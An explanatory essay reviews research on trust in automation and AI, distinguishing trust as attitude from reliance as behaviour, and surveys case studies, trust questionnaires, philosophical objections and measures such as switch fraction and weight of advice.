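# Trust in automation as belief and as reliance, and whether explanations make trust in AI appropriate

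## Automation, AI advice and the problem of relying on it

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, such as an autopilot or a program that lists the abnormalities in an X-ray. This definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on why people rely on such technology too much or too little. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives a narrower definition in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard. Under that definition, a device is automation only if it independently does a job that a human used to do. The wider definition fits AI systems better, because many of them offer an answer and leave a person to decide what to do with it.

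Lee and See begin with two opposite kinds of failure. One is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes out, the cable from its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed alone and so ignores wind and current, and the autopilot could not detect the switch. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship off course until, the following night, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See put the drift at 24 hours. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), gives more than 34, nearly the whole voyage.

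The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plot could only agree with it. The receiver's display showed two abbreviations meaning that the satellite fix was no longer valid and that the unit had switched to dead reckoning. No officer noticed them until after the grounding. The crew relied instead on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate drifted more than 200 metres apart. With the satellite signal gone, both estimates used the same compass and speed readings, so the alarm did not sound. An independent radio-navigation receiver on the bridge gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, but one officer testified that he did not use it to check the GPS. Lookouts reported red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and the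 second officer did not act on the reports.

In *Safety Recommendation* (1997), its letter to the cruise line, the Board listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first among the probable causes, ahead of poor training, poor design and the second officer's inaction. The company had bought none of the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The officers had some reason for their confidence, because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, but they misjudged its condition on that voyage.

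Lee and See's opposite case concerns paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. It comes from *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) by Shoshana Zuboff of the Harvard Business School, who studied three mills. The picture was more mixed than that summary suggests, because the same change of equipment produced both distrust and over-reliance. According to The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Computer transformations in the world of workers* (1988), computers left some pulp-mill workers dependent on a machine they did not trust, while others relied on the screen so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the mill floor unless it appeared on the screen.

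An earlier paper by Zuboff (1981), *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, describes a clearer case of rejection. A bank installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its twenty analysts, and six months later none of them had used it. The analyst Zuboff quotes objected, "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" and did not complain of wrong answers. People can evidently decline to use a system without doubting its accuracy.

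The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley (1997) gave the two errors their standard names. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or can bias their decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. They also use a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people left working with the machine. Abuse can lead to either misuse or disuse.

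They found that disuse commonly starts with false alarms. When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches it 99% of the time but also goes off in 1% of the hours without a fault. Over 1,000 hours, the crew will hear about ten false alarms and one true one. A crew that learns to ignore such an alarm is behaving sensibly, but will probably ignore the true one too.

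Lee and See warn that it is a simplification to say people either use automation or don't, since they often rely on a system to varying degrees. Research on AI advice mostly keeps this two-way split and applies it case by case, so overreliance means following wrong advice and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

### A person, a case and a piece of advice

On the Royal Majesty, the automation acted and people were supposed to watch it. In most of the newer experiments, an AI system gives advice on a case and a person decides. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the human as judge. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) already surveyed more than 100 papers, and called for common frameworks because their tasks, forms of assistance and measures varied so much.

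The arrangement has two formats, which Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues call the one-step and two-step workflows in *Who Goes First?* (2022). In the one-step format, the person sees the case and the advice together and then answers. In the two-step format, the person commits to a provisional answer before seeing the advice and may then revise it. Other papers, including *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), use the terms "AI-first" and "human-first" decisions.

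A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the two-step format. Participants read a person's profile, make a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the AI system's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language. To show that they have read it, they pick out the features the AI highlighted. Then they make a final prediction and rate their confidence again.

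Researchers like the two-step format because it records a person's answer before they see the advice. In a one-step trial, someone whose answer matches the advice may have followed it or may have reached the same answer alone, and researchers cannot tell which. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Twenty used the two-step format and four used the one-step format, with some using both.

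But asking people to answer first also changes how they use the advice. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI system's output from the start, and the other saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnoses. They took no longer, but found the AI less useful. Those who saw the output from the start gained only slightly from it, although the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also followed its mistakes.

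The study is small, with nineteen participants, and the evidence on whether people make better decisions when they answer before seeing the AI's advice is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* cites work in which answering first reduced overreliance and other work that found no difference in accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial with clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference. The two-step format is therefore useful for measuring reliance, but this evidence doesn't establish that it is the better way to work. Its figures may also understate how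 readily people follow advice they see from the start.

The experiments differ from working life in other ways. In 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Experimenters may also influence what participants think of the AI before they use it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), before seeing any advice, the control group read that their AI financial adviser comments on every decision and that this approach leads to better decisions.

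### One loan, explained five ways

Many of these experiments add an explanation, which is information shown with an output and meant to show why the system produced it. A single invented case makes the main kinds easier to compare. A loan officer is considering an applicant who earns a good salary, owes 40% of a year's income and missed a payment last spring. The AI system predicts that the applicant will default.

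| Kind of explanation | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Existing debt: +35 points. Missed payment: +20. Salary: −5. |
| Similar examples | Three past borrowers with files close to this one. Two defaulted and one repaid. |
| Counterfactual | Had the applicant's debts been 25% of income, the prediction would have been "will repay". |
| Stated confidence | Will default: 70%. |
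| Text from a language model | "The applicant already carries heavy debt for this income, and the recent missed payment suggests that the budget is under strain." |

The numbers in the first row show each input's share of the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average. If the system puts the average applicant's chance of default at 20% and this applicant's at 70%, a feature-importance method divides the 50-point difference among the inputs, here as 35 + 20 − 5 = 50. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the shares follow directly from the weights. For a more complicated model, software has to estimate them, often by changing the inputs and recording how the prediction changes.

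Similar examples require more judgment from the loan officer, who has to decide whether the three borrowers resemble the applicant in ways that matter. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have reversed the output. It is easy to read too much into one. The counterfactual in the table means that the model would have predicted repayment if the applicant had smaller debts, but the applicant might still have defaulted.

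Stated confidence measures how sure the system is without giving a reason, but researchers commonly test it alongside explanations. If a 70% risk score is accurate, about 70 of every 100 applicants who receive it will default, but the score may not be accurate. Fogliato and colleagues showed their radiologists a percentage for every finding, marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle, and warned them that the percentages might not match real frequencies.

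Text from a language model reads most like a reason a colleague would give. But a model can write a plausible paragraph about debt and missed payments whether or not those inputs affected the prediction, and the loan officer cannot tell from the wording. The officer can also object to the explanation and get a reply from the system. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites studies in which such exchanges helped people rely on advice more appropriately than a fixed explanation did, and others in which people followed the AI when it was wrong.

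### Two questions

The officers of the Royal Majesty presumably relied on the GPS because they trusted it, but people's reliance does not always match their trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could come to harm. They hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Zuboff describes a bank data analyst who had little or no trust in the computer system but depended on it for most of her information and reworked its calculations by hand. *Annie, Are You Okay?* mentions radiologists who rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much. The first question is therefore whether trust governs reliance, and if so how strongly.

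The second question is whether explanations bring either belief or reliance into line with what a system can do. An explanation might improve one without changing the other. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a finding that displaying a model's confidence can bring a user's trust closer to the level the model warrants. Raees and Papangelis, looking at behaviour, list displays of the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right, rejecting it when it is wrong, and being able to tell the difference.

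Telling good advice from bad is hard, and making people follow advice more or less often does not make them better at it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. People overriding at random would produce the same ratio if the advice were right about 68% of the time, so the ratio alone does not show how well participants judged the advice. A comparison between the experiment's conditions is more informative. These varied how the advice appeared, including whether it came with an explanation in natural language. Participants' rate of following the AI differed across the conditions, but their ability to tell its good advice from its bad did not.

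## Trust as a belief and an attitude

Researchers must define trust before they can test whether it governs reliance. They have used the word for a belief about a machine, a feeling towards it, a readiness to use it, and the use itself. Under the last definition, the claim that trust drives use is circular.

Lee and See organise the definitions of trust using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who explain behaviour through three earlier steps. People form beliefs from experience and the information they receive. These beliefs inform an attitude, which Lee and See call an "affective evaluation", so it includes a feeling for or against something. The attitude inclines a person towards an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

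The loan officer in the earlier example believes that the AI system predicted most of last year's defaults correctly. That belief makes the officer comfortable with the system, and so the officer intends to follow its prediction about the next applicant. The officer may still not follow it, because a manager may insist on a second opinion. Lee and See mention operators who trust their automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. Lee and See therefore define trust as an attitude. Researchers who define it as an intention or a behaviour can easily attribute an effect of workload to trust.

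### Where the definitions sit

The psychologist Julian Rotter defined trust in 1967 as an expectancy that one can rely on another's word or promise, which is close to a belief. But Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) point out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that the items in his questionnaire concern strangers and parents in general, so it measures something broader, namely how readily a person trusts anyone. They call this readiness the propensity to trust and treat it as a stable trait, which matters most before a person knows anything about the other party.

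Mayer and colleagues' own definition became the standard one for trust between people. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what somebody else does, based on an expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other. This willingness is an intention, which they distinguish from actually taking a risk. They also distinguish trust from prediction. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and this makes employees less willing to bring any. The distinction between trust and prediction matters less for machines. The boss's interests run against the messenger's, whereas a GPS receiver that predictably gives the right position provides most of what a navigator wants from it.

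A few authors treat trust as a behaviour, namely the act of exposing oneself to risk. AI researchers usually use Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude.

The two leading definitions of trust can be reconciled. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen describe a driver who says the car's navigation system is good at finding the best route in rush hour but takes the usual road anyway. The driver's words express an attitude, and the choice of road expresses an intention. On their model, a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. A driver with an important meeting to reach can therefore trust the system in Lee and See's sense, as an attitude, but not in Mayer's, as an intention.

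Some writers loosely call trust a cognitive belief to distinguish it from reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, call trust "a cognitive attitude" and contrast it with the behaviour of dependence, their word for reliance. "Cognitive" there seems to mean only that trust is in the mind. Elsewhere, psychologists use the word more narrowly, calling trust cognitive when it rests on evidence of someone's abilities and affective when it rests on an emotional response. Lee and See treat beliefs as the basis of trust and feeling as part of trust itself.

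Whether trust is a belief or an attitude matters because beliefs and feelings may respond to different things. If trust were only a belief, telling people the accurate error rate should be enough to correct it. Lee and See think that people partly reason their way to trust and partly take it from rules and reputation. In one study they cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this. They give feeling the largest role, however, and think it affects reasoning more than reasoning affects it. Some of their evidence is only distantly related to automation. In a gambling experiment, healthy players showed skin responses before making risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they could say which ones were risky. A more relevant example is one of Zuboff's plant operators, who used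 to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable working away from those sights and sounds after computerisation.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See group the beliefs that underlie trust in a system under performance, process and purpose, a scheme Lee developed with Neville Moray in 1992. Performance is what the automation does. For the loan officer, this is the record of how many applicants repaid after the system predicted that they would. Process is how the system works and whether that method suits the case. The officer may learn that it compares debt with monthly income, which sounds sensible for a salaried applicant but less so for a farmer paid once a year after the harvest. Purpose is why the system was built and whether people are using it as its designers intended. If the bank bought it to assess personal loans, the officer has reason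 to be cautious about using it for a small business's application.

The scheme resembles Mayer and colleagues' account of trust between people, which names ability, integrity and benevolence. Purpose is the weakest match because its counterpart, benevolence, is a motive, and a loan system has no motives. Lee and See respond that automation reflects its designers' intentions, so the officer can still reasonably ask whose goals the system serves. The answer would matter if, for instance, the vendor earned a fee on every approved loan.

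People also infer one basis of trust from another. They take a long run of correct predictions as evidence of a sound method, and they expect a sound method to predict well. Lee and See argue that trust suffers when these inferences conflict with what a person observes, and that trust with several bases is steadier than trust with one. An officer who knows only the track record may abandon the system after a bad week, while one who also knows the method may see that all the bad predictions concerned farmers. Most of the explanations described earlier, such as a list of the features that raised an applicant's risk, give information about process, whereas a stated confidence of 70% gives information about performance.

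Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in automation would develop in the same order as trust between romantic partners, from predictability through dependability to faith. In an experiment published in 1996, Muir and Moray found the opposite order, with faith important early on. The operators had read a description of what the automation was for, so they began with a good deal of trust in its purpose. Lee and See conclude that these three are levels of description rather than stages, and that people can start from whichever one they have information about.

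The moral side of trust has become more prominent with newer systems. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates performance trust from moral trust, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. It cites a study of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality was stronger for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A finding about trust in an AI that reads X-rays may therefore not carry over to a chatbot, even if the questionnaire is the same.

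### Trust before, during and after use

Trust also varies with the person and the occasion. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, covered 127 eligible studies from 101 papers, dated January 2002 to June 2013, and sorted the variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the task and the setting. Learned trust comes from the person's knowledge and experience of the system. Pak and colleagues (2017), summarizing these layers in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, write that age and culture affect dispositional trust and that the type of task affects situational trust. A loan officer might dislike computers in general, rely on one at the end of a busy month, and come to trust a particular system after fifty good predictions.

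Limited evidence in Lee and See suggests that people with a trusting disposition may catch more of an automated system's failures than less trusting people do. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but they offer this as something to investigate.

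A disposition to trust people also differs from a disposition to trust machines. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a validation study from the Australian science agency CSIRO, 270 Americans each read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed well or badly. Those inclined to trust machines reported more trust in the systems that performed well. An inclination to trust other people was not significantly associated with trust in any of the three. In a second study, the descriptions varied the system's integrity instead of its performance, and trust in other people was associated with trust in some of the systems. Perhaps general trust in others matters when people judge whether a system deals fairly, but the results were inconsistent.

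The layers are a reason not to read too much into a level of trust. Two people may report the same amount, one out of enthusiasm for technology and the other after months of checking. Comparisons between countries are harder still. Everett and colleagues cite a review in which average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia, and they warn that people in different countries may understand the questions or use the answer scales differently. Hoff and Bashir's evidence also ends in 2013. Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026) complain in *Trust in AI Revisited* that the frameworks researchers have carried over from automation to AI remain largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

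### Measuring trust with a questionnaire

Researchers cannot observe an attitude, so they mostly ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), which appeared as a journal article in 2000. People rate its twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and the other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

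Jian and colleagues built the questionnaire from 96 words connected with trust, which seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped to select. A group of 120 people rated how closely each word related either to trust or to distrust, and another group judged how similar pairs of words were. A cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, gave twelve clusters, and each became a statement in the questionnaire. Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would be perfect opposition. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are the two ends of one scale. Many researchers who use the questionnaire therefore reverse the five distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all twelve answers into one score.

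The correlation is much weaker support for this than it seems, because it was calculated across words, and nobody in that study was rating a system they had used. It shows that English speakers treat "trust" and "distrust" as opposites in meaning, but not whether a person who trusts a given machine more also distrusts it less. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's scale database (2025) add that the tested items were words, while the finished questionnaire consists of statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements.

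Scharowski and colleagues did test them, with 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI behaved well in one video and badly in the other. In the bad versions, the car approached a crosswalk apparently without slowing for a pedestrian, and the chatbot gave wrong answers, for example that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the questionnaire, with "AI" in place of "system".

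Scharowski and colleagues then used factor analysis, which examines which answers rise and fall together across people and tests how many underlying quantities, or factors, would account for the pattern. A one-factor model fitted badly, and a model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted better. On a common index of misfit, the one-factor model scored 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103. Both missed the researchers' target of below 0.06, although the two-factor model met their standard on two other indices.

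A 2008 study of 60 students found the same split between trust and distrust. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) found it again in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, using 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army Research Laboratory experiments. Before the analysis, they excluded anyone who gave the same answer to all twelve statements. They also excluded anyone who gave mostly the same number to the trust items as to the distrust items, because they considered such answers contradictory. Two factors still emerged, even though these exclusions may have removed some people who meant what they said, if trust and distrust really are separate.

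The split between trust and distrust is solid, but its meaning is less certain. All the trust items are favourable and all the distrust items are unfavourable, and people often respond differently to favourable and unfavourable wording regardless of the subject. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce two factors by itself. They reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that distrust rose with negative feelings while trust was more closely tied to positive ones. But the mood questionnaire also consists of favourable and unfavourable words, so its results don't entirely rule out a wording effect.

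Their average scores show how much the split matters in practice.

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, good answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, dangerous driving | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. Because the two scores changed by almost the same amount in opposite directions, a researcher with a single score would have reached the same conclusion about which AI people trusted. Scharowski and colleagues still strongly advise against combining them. The CSIRO researchers also found two factors, but they averaged all twelve items and got a score that clearly distinguished good systems from bad ones.

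A single score is more likely to mislead when the differences are subtle. If a newcomer has no opinion of a system and answers 1 to everything, the seven trust items contribute 1 each and the five distrust items, after reversal, contribute 7 each, for an average of 3.5. An experienced user who has seen the system do well and badly might average 4 on trust and 5.2 on distrust before reversal, which gives the same combined score, although only the newcomer needs more information. Similarly, if an explanation makes people less suspicious by a full point but no more confident, the combined score rises by only 0.42, which a small experiment could easily miss. Studies that report one score can support a claim that people trusted one system more than another, but they are weak evidence that an explanation had no effect on trust, and they cannot show whether a middling score comes from ignorance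 or from mixed experience.

Other weaknesses affect both scores. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that the original questionnaire skews answers towards the positive, so a score above the midpoint is not by itself a sign of high trust. The questionnaire also mixes different steps of the chain, since "The system is reliable" is a belief and "I am confident in the system" is nearer to an attitude. Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can, or even should, fully separate beliefs from attitudes, because people who say they trust a tool often mean that it works.

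Different questionnaires do not necessarily measure the same kind of trust. One review counted 30 questionnaires, plus many single questions that researchers wrote for one study. *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs* compared Jian's questionnaire with one based on Lee and See's performance, process and purpose, and found that they measure different things. When two experiments on explanations find different effects on trust, one of the first things to check is whether they used the same questionnaire.

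The CSIRO study offers some support for a link between trust and intention. Trust scores and the other variables together accounted for more than 70% of the variation in people's stated intention to follow a system, and trust was the only significant predictor when all the variables were included. But participants reported their trust and their intentions in one sitting, about a system they had only read about. The evidence on whether trust scores are related to what people actually do is much less encouraging.

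### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think that all these questionnaires measure something other than trust. On the standard view, trust is reliance on someone plus an extra factor. For Annette Baier, the extra factor is the other person's good will, so trusting means accepting vulnerability to ill will that one does not expect. For Katherine Hawley, it is a commitment that the other person has taken on. Software has no will and makes no commitments. Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley conclude that people can rely on AI, as they rely on a chair or a clock, but cannot trust it.

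Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, answers that philosophers have never agreed on what extra factor separates trust from reliance, even between people. The paper cites Richard Holton's example of a confidence trickster, who relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. This shows only that relying on good will is not enough for trust, whereas the case against trusting machines requires that trust be impossible without it. Ferrario's other example is a stronger objection to that case. In professional life, people often trust a colleague for competence and reliability, with little thought for anyone's feelings or morals. Defenders of the standard view can reply that this too is mere reliance, but then much of what people ordinarily call trust at work is not trust.

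Ferrario's own proposal is to treat trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees, rather than as a special relationship. The less effort a person puts into monitoring a system while relying on it appropriately, the more they trust it. A loan officer who recalculates every prediction relies on the system with much less trust than one who checks every fiftieth. The proposal fits Zuboff's distrustful bank analyst rather well, but people may stop checking for reasons other than confidence. An officer with forty files to finish by five o'clock will check less, and Lee and See would attribute that to workload, not trust.

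Everett and colleagues argue that even if the philosophers are right about what AI is, how people treat it remains an open question, and psychologists can study the attitude without settling whether it makes sense. They cite a study in which participants thought it natural to speak of trusting an AI system, but not of trusting the moon or a number. This is weaker support than it first appears, since people also say they trust their brakes without believing that brakes have good intentions. Mayer's definition also allows for Everett and colleagues' argument. It requires only that the trusting person perceives the other party as acting with volition, and people may perceive that in a chatbot whether or not it is there.

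There is some evidence that trusting a machine differs from trusting a person. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller. Some knew it was automatic, and others thought it was a human operator. How participants thought others saw them affected whether they delegated to the supposed human, but not whether they delegated to the machine. Trust was more closely tied to delegation when participants knew the controller was a machine. If the philosophers' extra factor were the only thing that made trust worth measuring, one would expect trust to be more closely tied to delegation when participants thought the controller was human.

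In empirical work, the dispute mostly affects how to interpret the scores. Someone who regards an AI system as a mere tool has no good answer to "The system has integrity" or "The system is deceptive". If they answer "not at all" to both, they appear less trusting on the first item and less distrustful on the second, though they have expressed no opinion about how well the system works. Researchers who accept the objection should drop such items, or at least report them separately. The dispute also bears on who is to blame when things go wrong. Everett and colleagues cite critics who fear that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility from developers to their products.

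This dispute does not change the results. If people who score higher on Jian's questionnaire follow advice more often, that remains true whether the score measures trust, confidence or an illusion of good will. Both sides also agree that people can rely on machines, so an experiment that records whether someone followed the advice does not need a theory of trust.

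## Reliance as behaviour

Reliance is acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Researchers can observe it without knowing what a person believes or feels. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as an action rather than an attitude. One of its examples is a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to act differently.

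Observing reliance can still be difficult, because people sometimes rely on a system by doing nothing.

### Alarms and silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is doing nothing while the alarm is silent. The officers of the Royal Majesty heard no position alarm, so they had nothing to comply with, and their mistake was to rely on the silence.

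Compliance makes sense if an alarm usually means a fault, and reliance makes sense if silence usually means there is no fault. In the earlier example, with one fault in 1,000 hours, most alarms are false, but only about one silent hour in 100,000 contains a fault. So the crew should check the instruments before acting on the alarm, but can get on with other work while it is silent.

More false alarms would make the alarm less believable but would hardly change the chance that a silent hour hides a fault. If the alarm missed half of all faults instead of 1%, about one silent hour in 2,000 would hide a fault, and the crew would have more reason to watch the instruments themselves. So false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance on silence. (Misses also reduce the share of alarms that are true, but only slightly where false alarms are rare.) Designers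 usually accept the false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they set thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible.

People only partly behave as this reasoning predicts. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for faults. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded falsely 32 times in 80 trials but missed no faults, and a fourth group's missed 32 of 40 faults but never sounded falsely. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

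As predicted, students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.37 and 0.41 seconds) but tracked the target less well, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms harmed performance more than predicted. They slowed responses to true alarms to 1.69 seconds and also worsened tracking while the alarm was silent. Students with this alarm could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, because the alarm never missed a fault.

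That experiment had about eight students in each group, so its result needed a second test. It was also unrealistic, because in each condition either the alarm or its silence was always right. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", and both cues were sometimes wrong. When red cues were right 90% of the time, students complied with them about equally whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, students did not rely on green cues at all, although 90% of the green cues were correct.

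One earlier explanation was that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. It fits this experiment poorly, because every trial showed a cue and ended with feedback. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so they go back to checking whenever they lose any confidence in the system. False alarms do not always affect compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates despite different false-alarm rates.

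### What the measures record

Many AI systems give an answer on every case, so users cannot rely on the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Researchers measure reliance on such systems in several ways, and the same person can look reliant by one measure and independent by another.

The simplest measure of reliance is whether people switch the system on. Zuboff's bank analysts, who left their credit program unused for six months, would score zero. For a self-driving car, Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, suggests recording how often the driver activates the system and when the driver leaves its steering and braking uncorrected. In a laboratory study by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, 236 people chose for each house whether to estimate the price themselves or have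 an AI system do it. These choices show that someone handed over the task, but not how closely the person supervised the system afterwards.

A common measure of reliance on advice is the agreement fraction, the percentage of final decisions that match the AI system's advice. Its basic flaw is that it counts matches that would have occurred without the advice. Suppose a loan officer and an AI system, each working alone, would make the same prediction for 65 of 100 applicants. If the officer ignores the advice, agreement is still 65%, even though there is no reliance. Agreement also rises when the task is easy. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree on 82% of them.

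The switch fraction avoids this by counting the cases in which people change their first answer to match the advice. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) prefers it for that reason. If the loan officer switches in 7 of the 35 cases of disagreement, agreement is 72%, but the switch fraction is 7 ÷ 35 = 20%. Researchers do not always use the same denominator, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know which one each used. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) analyses reliance only where the first answer and the advice differ, whereas Raees and Papangelis define the switch fraction as a percentage of all decisions, which here would give 7%.

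Counting how often people switch to a model's answer can miss some reliance, because people may also rely on advice that confirms their first answer. In the experiment reported in *Why not both?* (2023), participants rated how much they had relied on a model's prediction. They rated their reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29% of the trials where they and the model agreed, which supports the complaint that agreement can overstate reliance. In the other 71%, they rated it 3 or higher, but a count of switches would exclude all of those trials.

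When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who first estimates a flight distance at 400 km, receives advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. The person moved 50 km of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, and 48% when the description suggested it would be good.

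The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero. It also exaggerates small movements when the two are close. Someone who goes from 499 km to 502 km after advice of 500 km gets a weight of 3. Researchers usually lower values above 1 to 1 and raise negative values to 0. In one study in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, this affected only 2.67% of observations. A bigger problem is that averages can hide what people did. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone went halfway, or that half the people copied the advice and the other half ignored it, in which case many people would also copy advice that was seriously wrong.

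A single ratio cannot measure how much people rely on each of two advisers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fitted a weight to each source when forecasters saw recommendations from a company's AI system and from a personal one. The forecasters gave 0.35 of the weight to their own first estimates, 0.37 to the company's system and 0.28 to the personal system.

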